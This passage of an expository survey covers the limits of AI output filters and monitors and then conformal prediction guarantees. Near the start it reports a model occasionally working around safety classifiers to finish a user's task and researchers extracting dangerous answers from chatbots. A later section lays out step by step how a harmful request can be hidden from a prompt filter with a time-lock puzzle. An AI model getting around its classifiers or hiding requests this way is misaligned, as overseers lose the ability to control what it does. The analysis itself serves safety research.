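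A company can reduce the number of blocks by loosening its rules, without making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the model may now look for security flaws in source code, though still not in compiled programs. The classifiers flagged every harmful example in the company's own cybersecurity test, so that test can no longer show what they miss. Anthropic judges that getting past them is extremely difficult but not impossible. It also reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers during internal use to finish a user's task.

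Researchers at Cisco got past other safeguards and obtained potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The article also reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

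That second case looks like a plain false refusal, but others are harder to classify. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made a virus spread more easily, and the applicant had ties to a military research institute, but vaccine research often uses the same methods. Counting a block as right or wrong requires knowing the correct label, and even experts may not agree on one for research like this.

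## Which rules can a filter or monitor enforce without error?

Better training can lower a filter's error rate, but for some output rules no amount of data or computing power can bring it to zero. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) identify these rules in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A rule is decidable if a single algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether the rule forbids any given string. They prove that when a model can emit every finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable.

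### Turning an exact filter into an algorithm

Half of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm decides the rule, a filter can run it on every output.

For the other half, suppose that somebody has an exact filter. It may take the prompt into account, so the proof has to find a suitable prompt. For any string w, the following steps determine whether the rule forbids it:

1. Run the model on one combination of prompt and random seed after another until it produces w. The search always ends, because the model can emit every string.
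2. Give the filter w and the prompt that produced it.
3. Read the verdict. An exact filter blocks w if and only if the rule forbids w.

These steps are an algorithm that decides the rule. No such algorithm exists for an undecidable rule, so no exact filter exists either.

A filter for an undecidable rule must also make infinitely many errors. If it gave the wrong verdict on only finitely many strings, adding a table of the right verdicts for those strings would make it exact, which is impossible. This holds even if nobody knows which strings belong in the table, because the proof only requires that the table exist. A filter that misses no violations must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs, and a filter that never blocks a permitted output must let infinitely many forbidden ones through.

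A filter that is itself a language model faces the same limit. Randomness doesn't help, since every randomised filter errs on some output with probability at least one half. Amer and colleagues prove that if a rule forbids infinitely many strings, no general tool can determine from the code of every filter whether that filter misses any of them, even if the rule is decidable. An auditor may still be able to prove that a particular filter misses nothing.

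### Decidable and undecidable rules

A small change to a rule can make it undecidable. The table assumes a model that can emit every string.

| What the rule forbids | Does an exact filter exist? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A finite automaton can find the phrase in one pass |
| Text with mismatched brackets | Yes | A parser can check the nesting |
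| False statements about adding whole numbers | Yes | An algorithm can settle every such statement |
| False statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers | No | Gödel's first incompleteness theorem |
| Programs that delete a file in their first 1,000 steps on a given input | Yes | Running the program for 1,000 steps gives the answer |
| Programs that ever delete a file on a given input | No | The halting problem |

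The last row follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P without touching any files and then deletes one. The second program deletes a file exactly when P stops, so a filter that classified every such program correctly would solve the halting problem. A similar argument applies to any rule that depends only on the actions a program performs, unless the rule forbids all programs or none.

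No filter can pass all the true statements of arithmetic and block all the false ones. If one could, a machine could list exactly the true statements by running every statement through the filter, and Gödel's theorem implies that no machine can produce that list. Constrained decoding, which builds the rule into the decoder, has the same limit, because a generator that emits only true statements of arithmetic must leave out infinitely many true ones.

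Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead their recipient to do something harmful, but they assume a recipient who exactly executes any program in a message, with unlimited time and memory. People do not behave like this, and they note that the result is not a theorem about persuasion. It therefore leaves open whether a rule such as "give no useful help with chemical weapons" is decidable, since that depends on how someone turns the rule into a precise set of strings.

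A rule can be undecidable even though many individual cases are easy. Proof-carrying code, which Schneider describes, makes use of this. Each program arrives with a proof that it obeys the rule, and software checks the proof before running the program. A filter that passes only programs with valid proofs misses no violations, but it blocks safe programs that come without a proof.

### Why a monitor can enforce more than a filter

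A filter has to predict what a program will do, whereas a monitor can wait until the program tries to do it. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), give the example of a rule that no program may write to a disk's boot sector, the part that a computer reads when it starts. No check made before running can decide, for every program, whether it will obey this rule. A monitor can enforce the rule by checking the address of each attempted write and stopping the program if the address lies in the boot sector. It never interferes with a program that runs forever without attempting such a write, and nobody has to know in advance that the program will behave this way.

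Checks made before a program runs can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs. Monitors can enforce all of these properties and others. For rules about sequences of actions, Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences are forbidden. Their proof assumes that the monitor observes every action and can stop each one before it takes effect.

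Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. In the second state, the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message.

A monitor loses its advantage over a filter when the forbidden action is delivering a text. If a chatbot can only show replies to a user, the monitor has to judge each reply before delivering it, as a filter would. If an agent makes payments, a monitor can check each payment's amount and recipient without understanding the text that led to it. Some harmful programs fall between these cases because they perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and the harm lies in what the file contains.

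A monitor that waits for a violation may detect it when a task is half finished, for example after a program has taken money from one account but before it has added it to another. Software may then have to undo the completed steps, whereas a check before the program ran would have found the problem before any money moved. Waiting also works only if stopping is always possible and harmless, which was not the case for the water tank.

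### Rules that stopping a program cannot enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a run violates at a specific point and cannot later repair. Access control is a safety property, since a violation occurs when someone attempts an operation they have no right to perform, but two other common security requirements are not.

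A ban on information flow forbids a program from revealing a secret through its behaviour. A program that prints 0 reveals something about the secret only if it would have printed something else had the secret been different. The violation depends on runs that did not take place, so a monitor that watches one run cannot detect it. Shields with a nonzero risk limit face a similar obstacle.

Availability requires that nobody wait forever for a resource. No finite run violates this rule, because the resource might still become free at the next step. A ten-second limit on waiting makes this rule a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce the limit, because stopping the program does not stop the clock. A monitor can enforce a limit of 1,000 program steps, since a stopped program takes no more steps. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can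 stop from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

Hamlen and colleagues also showed that some safety properties have a computable test but still cannot be enforced by any monitor. They found that rewriting a program before it runs can enforce some rules that a monitor cannot. Their example is a secret file whose existence must not affect what an untrusted program does. Deciding whether a program obeys this rule means comparing its behaviour with and without the file, which no algorithm can do in general. A rewriter avoids that decision by altering every program so that the directory listings it receives omit the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

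All these mechanisms need a complete list of the relevant actions. The monitor for messages works only if its definition of sending covers every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these ways may be buried deep in the system. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor.

### When an exact filter would take too long

A decidable rule can still take too much computation to enforce. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows this for filters with limited computing time. Its main theorem concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model behind it. The filter's designers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter cannot use the model's parameters.

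The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that can be created quickly but take a chosen amount of computation to solve. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder on division by n after each squaring, where n is the product of two secret primes. For example, if n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows the primes can instead divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder, 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large t, this shortcut remains fast, but cryptographers believe that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so extra processors do not help.

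The attack hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts the request with a key that comes from the solution of a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker generates an ordinary prompt with a language model, but uses these bits in place of the random numbers that normally select each token.
3. The target model works out the bits from the choice of tokens, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

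For example, if "Please explain" and "Could you explain" are equally likely openings, the choice between them can encode one bit of the message. If innocent prompts vary enough to encode the whole message, the attacker's prompts can follow almost the same distribution. A filter without time to solve the puzzle then cannot reliably block the attacker's prompts while passing innocent ones. A filter with as much computing time as the model could also solve the puzzle, but it would no longer run with little computation.

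Ball and colleagues describe two further versions that defeat every filter whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input's length. In the first, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and the proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the second, the model has a public key that the filter can also access, and the proof assumes secure public-key encryption.

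Their theorem about output filters holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. For every language model whose outputs vary enough, they construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. The measure represents an output's long-term effects in the world, so neither the model nor the filter has access to it. Their example of harm that is hard to see is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

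### Can judgement be separate from intelligence?

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. They apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to guard AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world but pursues no goals. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if the guard has to be as intelligent as the agent.

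The theorems prove only that some models defeat filters that use little compute, and the model in the main proof searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts in 2016. The conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that a filter imposed by an outside body should work whatever model it guards. This is a good reply when an auditor has to certify a model it cannot inspect. It is weaker for a developer who has good evidence that the model contains no such routine.

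The attack on prompt filters hides only the request, so an output filter can still recognise a reply that contains readable instructions for a bomb. The theorem about output filters does not rule this out, because its measure of harm depends on a puzzle hidden in the text. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Rewording each prompt before the model reads it might also defeat the attack by scrambling the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues prove that rewording fails against some attacks, but only for types of edit that a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) can survive. No known watermark provably survives every edit that preserves a text's meaning.

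A judge outside the model can therefore be useful, particularly if its computing power is comparable to the model's and the harm is visible in the text. Using one need not make the agent redundant, since doing a task and assessing someone else's work are different jobs. The conference version drops the sentence about intelligence and judgement from its abstract and recommends giving government auditors access to models' internals. The linear probe in Anthropic's 2026 classifiers already uses such access, so the theorems about external filters do not apply to it, though this does not prove that the probe works.

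### What the limits mean for real systems

Every deployed model has a length limit, so it can produce only finitely many outputs. In principle, a finite table listing the correct verdict for each output could therefore enforce any precisely defined rule without error. In practice, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the table would need more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows. For an undecidable rule, no algorithm can produce the correct table given only the length limit, and filling in some rows may require solving open mathematical problems.

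The decidability theorem also sets no minimum on the average error in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed distribution of outputs and any δ > 0, some filter misses no violation and wrongly refuses with probability below δ. This filter stores a finite list of the outputs that make up nearly all the traffic, passes the listed outputs that the rule permits and blocks everything else. Again, the proof gives no practical way to build the list. A filter for an undecidable rule could therefore have an error rate of one in ten or one in a billion, so developers have to measure the rate, as they do for trained classifiers.

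A low average does not protect against someone who searches for the errors. Let α be the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the least harm that such an output does. If no use has negative harm, the expected harm per use is at least

α · σ · λ.

If one use in a million is by an attacker, 1% of attacks succeed and each success causes $10 million of harm, the expected harm is 10 cents per use, or $1 million a day for a service with 10 million uses a day. This calculation does not include the filter's error rate on ordinary traffic.

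If a regulator requires that a system "never" produce text with some meaning or effect, there may therefore be no filter that can enforce the rule without also blocking permitted text. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate instead, for a specified pattern of use and kind of attacker. For agents, developers can often restate the rule in terms of actions. For example, they can run code where every deletion has to pass through a monitor, rather than judge whether the code would ever delete customer records. A chatbot's developers rarely have this option, because the harm usually comes from what a reader does with the text, where no monitor can intervene.

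## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Where no exact filter exists, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate. Conformal prediction takes such a rate and produces sets of answers just large enough to meet it on average. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs only a trained model and a calibration set.

### The split conformal method

In the form that Angelopoulos and Bates give, the method has four steps:

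1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is higher the worse answer y fits input x. For a classifier, a simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to label y.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
4. For a new input x, return every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

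With 99 calibration photographs and an error rate of α = 0.1, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the method returns every label the model gives a probability of at least 7%. For a photo that the model rates 60% fox squirrel, 25% grey squirrel, 10% marmot and 5% bucket, it returns fox squirrel, grey squirrel and marmot.

The same steps work when the answer is a number. The score can be the distance |y − f(x)| between the true value and the model's prediction, and the set is then the interval f(x) ± q.

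If the calibration set is too small, the method returns every possible answer. With α = 0.1 and eight examples, for instance, k is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite. A finite threshold needs at least nine calibration examples for an error rate of 10%, and at least 99 for an error rate of 1%.

### Why the coverage is correct

The proof depends only on how the score of the new case's true answer ranks among the 99 calibration scores. If no two of these 100 scores are equal, the set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means it is among the lowest 90 of all 100. If the 100 cases are also exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the probability of coverage is exactly 90/100.

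In general, the coverage probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up. Ties between scores can only raise it. The formula for k contains n + 1 because of this denominator. With 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, the 90th smallest score would give a coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, so the method takes the 91st.

The proof assumes nothing about the model's accuracy or the shape of the data's distribution. But if the score depends on the calibration examples, it must depend on the new case in the same way. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows how easily this condition can be broken. If engineers compare two models on the calibration set and keep the one with the lower error, the guarantee no longer holds, because the chosen model may fit those examples better than new ones.

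### One calibration set is a single draw

The 90% coverage is an average over many hypothetical repetitions, each with a new calibration set and a new case. A hospital that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for years has only one calibration set, so its long-run coverage may be higher or lower than 90%.

For independent draws without ties, this long-run coverage has exactly a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Coverage depends only on the ranks of the scores, so the scores can be rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage then equals the 90th smallest of 99 independent uniform random numbers. The standard deviation of the coverage is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

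| Calibration examples | Long-run coverage follows | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 90% | 3.0 points | about 16% |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 90% | 0.9 points | about 0.2% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples for most purposes, which usually puts the coverage between 88% and 92%.

### Coverage for a group or a person

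Even with unlimited calibration data, the 90% is an average over new cases, so coverage can be poor in one group, as with the easy and hard photographs described earlier.

Suppose a model predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Its errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 units for 90% of patients (group A) and between 0 and 40 units for the other 10% (group B). An interval of ±9.7 units around the prediction contains the true value for 90% of patients overall, but for 97% of group A and only 24% of group B.

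If the designers know the groups, they can calibrate each one separately. Group A then gets ±9 and group B gets ±36, and both have 90% coverage. But each group needs enough calibration examples of its own, and a random sample of 99 patients would contain only about ten from group B.

A patient might want more than this, namely a 90% chance of coverage for people exactly like them:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

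Here X is the patient's data, Y the true outcome and C(X) the interval. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) credits Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that no useful method can achieve this for every distribution. Any method that did would return intervals of infinite average length at almost every x, except at values that have a positive probability of occurring exactly. This is because no calibration patient has exactly the same age, history and test results as the new one. Without an assumption that similar patients have similar outcomes, the outcomes for patients exactly like the new one could be anything.

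Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 1 − α coverage in every subgroup, however defined, that contains at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use a method that misses at most a share αδ of all cases. Even if every miss falls in one subgroup containing a share δ of the population, the miss rate there is at most α. For 90% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least a tenth of the population, this approach needs 99% coverage overall. In the example, that means intervals of ±36 for everybody, four times as wide as group A needs. The main theorem is that no method can do essentially better, measured by the average length of the intervals.

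This result rules out protecting all subgroups at once, but methods can still protect groups chosen in advance, as separate calibration does. Barber and colleagues also give a method for groups of similar patients. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimates of a conditional mean or median, so the obstacle is not limited to intervals for single outcomes.

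A better score can also make coverage more even across groups, although this isn't guaranteed. Suppose a second model estimates the typical size of the error for each patient, and the score is the error divided by that estimate. If the estimates are 10 for group A and 40 for group B, a single threshold of 0.9 gives the right intervals, ±9 and ±36, without group labels. For classifiers, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a score that adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. The simple score above gives the shortest lists on average, but it tends to cover hard groups too little and easy groups too much.

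### Coverage does not measure usefulness

A bad model reaches the same coverage as a good one by returning larger sets. If one model's errors are always twice another's, its intervals are twice as wide. The classifier mentioned earlier, whose scores are noise, would list about 900 of 1,000 labels on average.

A program can achieve 90% coverage without looking at the input, by listing every label nine times in ten and no labels otherwise, but its sets are useless. Reports of coverage should therefore also include set sizes. Angelopoulos and Bates also recommend checking coverage separately for small and large sets. This would expose the program, because its coverage is 100% on full sets and 0% on empty ones.

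### Controlling other kinds of error

Coverage treats every miss alike. In a medical image, missing one pixel of a growth is less serious than missing all of it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has an upper limit B and never increases when the output becomes more cautious. Let λ be a setting for which higher values mean more cautious outputs, and let R(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples. The method picks the smallest λ with

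n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term counts the new case as having the worst possible loss. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α. With 99 examples, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration losses may add up to at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, at most nine of the 99 examples may be misses, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

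Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on a model that marks polyps (growths in the gut) in medical images, where the loss was the share of the polyp's pixels the model failed to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average loss on other images was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points over 1,000 random splits of the data. The guarantee still allows very uneven results, because the average loss is 10% whether the model misses a tenth of every polyp or misses one polyp in ten completely.

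The guarantee requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. Marking more pixels never causes more of a polyp to be missed, but it can raise or lower the share of marked pixels that are healthy. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise with caution, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. They propose replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, which works well only if the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two parts. A monotone loss makes the algorithm stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one example hardly changes the result, and stability keeps the risk under control. Other stable algorithms can therefore have a guarantee too.

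Both coverage and conformal risk control average over calibration sets. A high-probability bound instead limits how often the calibration set turns out to be misleading. It requires that

P(expected loss at the chosen setting ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over calibration sets and the expected loss is over new cases only. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) develops such bounds for general losses, and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) has the version for coverage.

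The stronger, high-probability guarantee requires larger sets. With 99 examples, a user who wants to be at least 95% sure that long-run coverage is 90% or more has to take the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which raises average coverage to 95%. With 999 examples, roughly the 915th score is enough, for an average coverage of about 91.5%. This guarantee suits someone who calibrates once and then relies on the threshold for a long time. It still concerns average coverage over new cases, so it gives group B no more protection than the ordinary version does.

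### Removing uncertain claims from an answer

A language model could answer an open question with any of countless texts, so a list of possible answers is not useful. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead treats a vague answer as a large set of precise ones. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct whether he was born in Hodgenville or Louisville, and an answer that makes no claims cannot be wrong. Removing details from an answer therefore makes it more likely to be correct, just as adding labels to a list makes the list more likely to include the right one.

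Their procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4 answers the question, then splits its answer into small separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The best method in their tests has GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counts how many support the claim, subtracting those that contradict it.
3. For each calibration question, a person labels every claim as true or false. The software finds the lowest threshold above which all the remaining claims are true.
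4. It sorts these thresholds and takes the k-th smallest, as in ordinary conformal prediction.
5. For a new question, it deletes every claim that scores below that value, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a text.

Suppose a calibration answer contains four claims with scores 5, 4, 3 and 2, and only the claim with score 3 is false. The threshold for this answer must be just above 3 to remove the false claim, which also removes the true claim that scored 2.

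The guarantee covers the answer as a whole. With probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is true. The proof uses the same rank argument, applied to thresholds instead of scores. A suitable threshold always exists because a high enough one deletes every claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three collections. On short biographies, only about a quarter of GPT-4's original answers were entirely correct. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions typed into Google, filtering raised the share by about 15 points, from roughly 75%, and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share by about as much and removed only a tenth of the claims. Each test used just 25 questions for calibration, so the measured share of correct answers varied between splits with a standard deviation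 of about 9 points.

In one problem, GPT-4 had to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It evaluated the middle term as i instead of −i and got 3i. The filter removed that step and the conclusion, leaving a correct partial solution with one term still to evaluate. In an answer about a Colombian high jumper, the filter removed every claim, and the user got a suggestion to try a search engine.

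### Keeping more of the answer

The method guarantees coverage only on average, so it can be less reliable for some groups of questions than for others. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied it to thousands of biographies and found that its reliability varied with how often people viewed the person's Wikipedia page. Their version lets the threshold depend on features of the question, so that coverage is correct within each chosen group. It keeps more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones, where the model is less certain.

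They also tried to reduce the number of deletions. On medical questions, the original method at a 90% level kept only 24% of claims on average. A learned combination of four confidence scores raised this to 39%. Because that still deleted most of the answer, they also let the level vary by question. The software picks a level that should keep about 70% of the claims and reports it to the user. On a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% level deleted nearly everything, while a 63% level kept nearly the whole answer.

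The reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured rates well. Reporting a level is more honest than giving an unqualified answer, but a level of 63% still allows a 37% chance that something in the medical advice is false. For the biographies, where the confidence scores were less informative, Cherian and colleagues had to relax the rule further, to allow up to three false claims per answer.

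Deleting claims one at a time can also remove steps that the rest of an argument depends on. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that √2 is irrational, in which the step "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²" and has no support if the filter deletes that earlier step. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) solves this by having a GPT model draw a graph of which steps depend on which. The filter then keeps a step only if it also keeps everything the step depends on, and calibration uses the same rule.

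Newer models still face a trade-off between factual and informative replies. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models reference texts that contained the answer, but strict factuality levels still often produced empty or uninformative replies. The usual measure misses this because it counts an empty reply as factual. They propose also reporting how many replies keep at least one claim and how many contain enough to answer the question. Larger models did not reliably give better confidence scores. In their tests, small models trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or outperformed large language models with much less computation.

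Filtering can only remove claims, so it cannot fix an answer that was already wrong or incomplete. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) also points out that a language model may invent new claims when it rewrites the surviving ones into fluent text. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof assumes that this does not happen. The 2026 paper instead calibrates the distribution from which the model samples its answers, so that the text needs no editing afterwards.

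### Where the labels come from

In all these methods, "true" means whatever the calibration labels count as true. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled every claim themselves, checking facts with Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by paid crowd workers. They also accepted subjective claims as true. Their labelling was careful but slow, and 50 questions per collection are too few to set a precise threshold.

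Later studies mostly use a model to produce the labels. Cherian and colleagues collected 8,516 biographies and used a language model to check the claims against Wikipedia passages. For the medical questions, they used GPT-3.5 both to write the answers and to check whether a reference answer supported each claim. Some of the reference answers were also written by a language model. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a trained text-comparison model to determine whether the reference supports a claim. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers questions that require combining several documents and uses labels from a verifier model in a test with 60 questions.

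Labels made this way allow much larger calibration sets, which reduces the random variation in coverage. They also introduce an error that more data does not reduce. Let η be the probability that a filtered answer contains a false claim although the labelling model would approve all of it. The theorem then guarantees true factuality only at the level

1 − α − η.

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a stated coverage of 90% may be only 85%. Estimating η requires some trustworthy labels, so a model can reduce the need for human labelling but not eliminate it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues compared human judgements with those of the small GPT-5 model they used to label claims.

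## When does conformal coverage fail?

Conformal coverage depends on the calibration examples and the new case being exchangeable. The blood-pressure model described earlier illustrates the main ways this condition can fail.

Coverage can fail under covariate shift, when the distribution of inputs changes but their relation to the answers stays the same. The model's intervals of ±9.7 units covered 97% of group A but only 24% of group B, which made up a tenth of the patients. If a new clinic raises group B's share to half, overall coverage drops from 90% to about 61%, even though coverage within each group stays the same.

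The relation between inputs and answers can also change. If a new version of the drug doubles all the model's errors, the same intervals cover only about 45% of the original mix of patients. In a related case called label shift, the frequency of each answer changes but the inputs that go with it don't, as when a disease becomes more common in winter but its symptoms stay the same.

The model may change even when the patients and the drug stay the same. A supplier might update it or run it at lower numerical precision, after which its scores are no longer comparable with the calibration scores.

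Finally, coverage can fail when someone chooses the inputs in response to the system. An attacker who searches for cases that the intervals miss can push the miss rate far above one in ten, much as testers did with output classifiers. A robot's planner can have a similar effect without an attacker when its actions lead to situations that the calibration set did not contain.

### A limit on the lost coverage

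Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much coverage such changes can cost. Their method gives each calibration example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the user must fix in advance, and takes a weighted quantile of the scores as the threshold. Let Z be the whole sequence of calibration examples followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with example i and the new case swapped. Then

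coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

d_TV is total variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, a swap changes no probabilities, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds, whatever the weights. Otherwise, the new case's score can exceed the threshold more often than example i's score would, but by at most d_TV(Z, Zⁱ). For independent data, d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new case.

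Suppose there are 1,000 independent calibration examples and the coverage target is 90%. The distribution drifts slowly, so an example k steps old is at a distance of at most 0.0001k from the new case. With equal weights, the loss in coverage is at most 10 points, so coverage is at least 80%. With weights of 0.99ᵏ, the loss is at most 2 points and coverage is at least 88%, but the threshold is less stable because the 1,000 weights add up to only about 99.

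The same weights help less after a sudden change. The bound on coverage loss is 37 points if the distribution changed completely 100 steps ago, and about 5 points if it changed 300 steps ago. Even a small loss matters when the target error rate is low, because losing 2 points of coverage raises a 1% error rate to 3%.

Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a 90% target, the ordinary method covered 85.2% and the version with weights of 0.99ᵏ covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%. In an election test, they used counties in the US Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote elsewhere, and the ordinary method covered 74.3%.

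Users rarely know the distances in the bound. Estimating them requires true answers from the new distribution, and a user with enough of them could recalibrate instead. Knowing that the data drift gradually is enough to choose sensible weights, but not to quantify the lost coverage.

The bound can also be much larger than the actual loss. When group B's share rises to half, the distance between the old and new distributions of the model's errors is 0.3. The bound allows a loss of about 51 points, whereas the actual loss is 29. Some changes don't lower coverage. If the model's errors shrink over time, the old intervals contain the true answer more often than intended. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) also cites a finding that, when the answer is a number, noisy calibration labels leave coverage intact in all but pathological cases.

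### Reweighting by the ratio of input densities

If only the inputs have changed, reweighting can restore the full guarantee. The method of Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, gives each calibration example a weight proportional to

w(x) = density of x among new inputs / density of x among calibration inputs.

In the hospital, this ratio is about 0.56 (0.5/0.9) for group A and 5 (0.5/0.1) for group B, so each calibration patient from group B counts nine times as much as one from group A. With a large calibration set, the threshold rises from 9.7 to 32. The wider intervals cover all of group A and 80% of group B, or 90% of patients overall.

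Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. After they made some kinds of input more common in the test data, ordinary coverage averaged 82.2% over 5,000 random splits. Reweighting with the true ratios raised the average to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits because a few heavily weighted examples strongly influenced the result. By the common formula (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each example's weight, the 1,000 calibration patients from the hospital have an effective sample size of only about 360 after reweighting.

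Reweighting works only if the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. If the new drug doubles every error but leaves the inputs unchanged, the ratio is 1 everywhere and reweighting does nothing. The user also needs to know the ratio. One way to estimate it is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones, which requires new inputs but not their answers. No ratio exists for a kind of input that could never have appeared in the calibration data. For label shift, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses the ratio of answer frequencies instead.

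The restored coverage is still an average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies what coverage a user can guarantee with the single calibration set they have. In one example, the density ratio is 21 in one region and about 0.99 everywhere else. Bounds that depend on the largest ratio treat this calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller, even though the distribution of most inputs has hardly changed.

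### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

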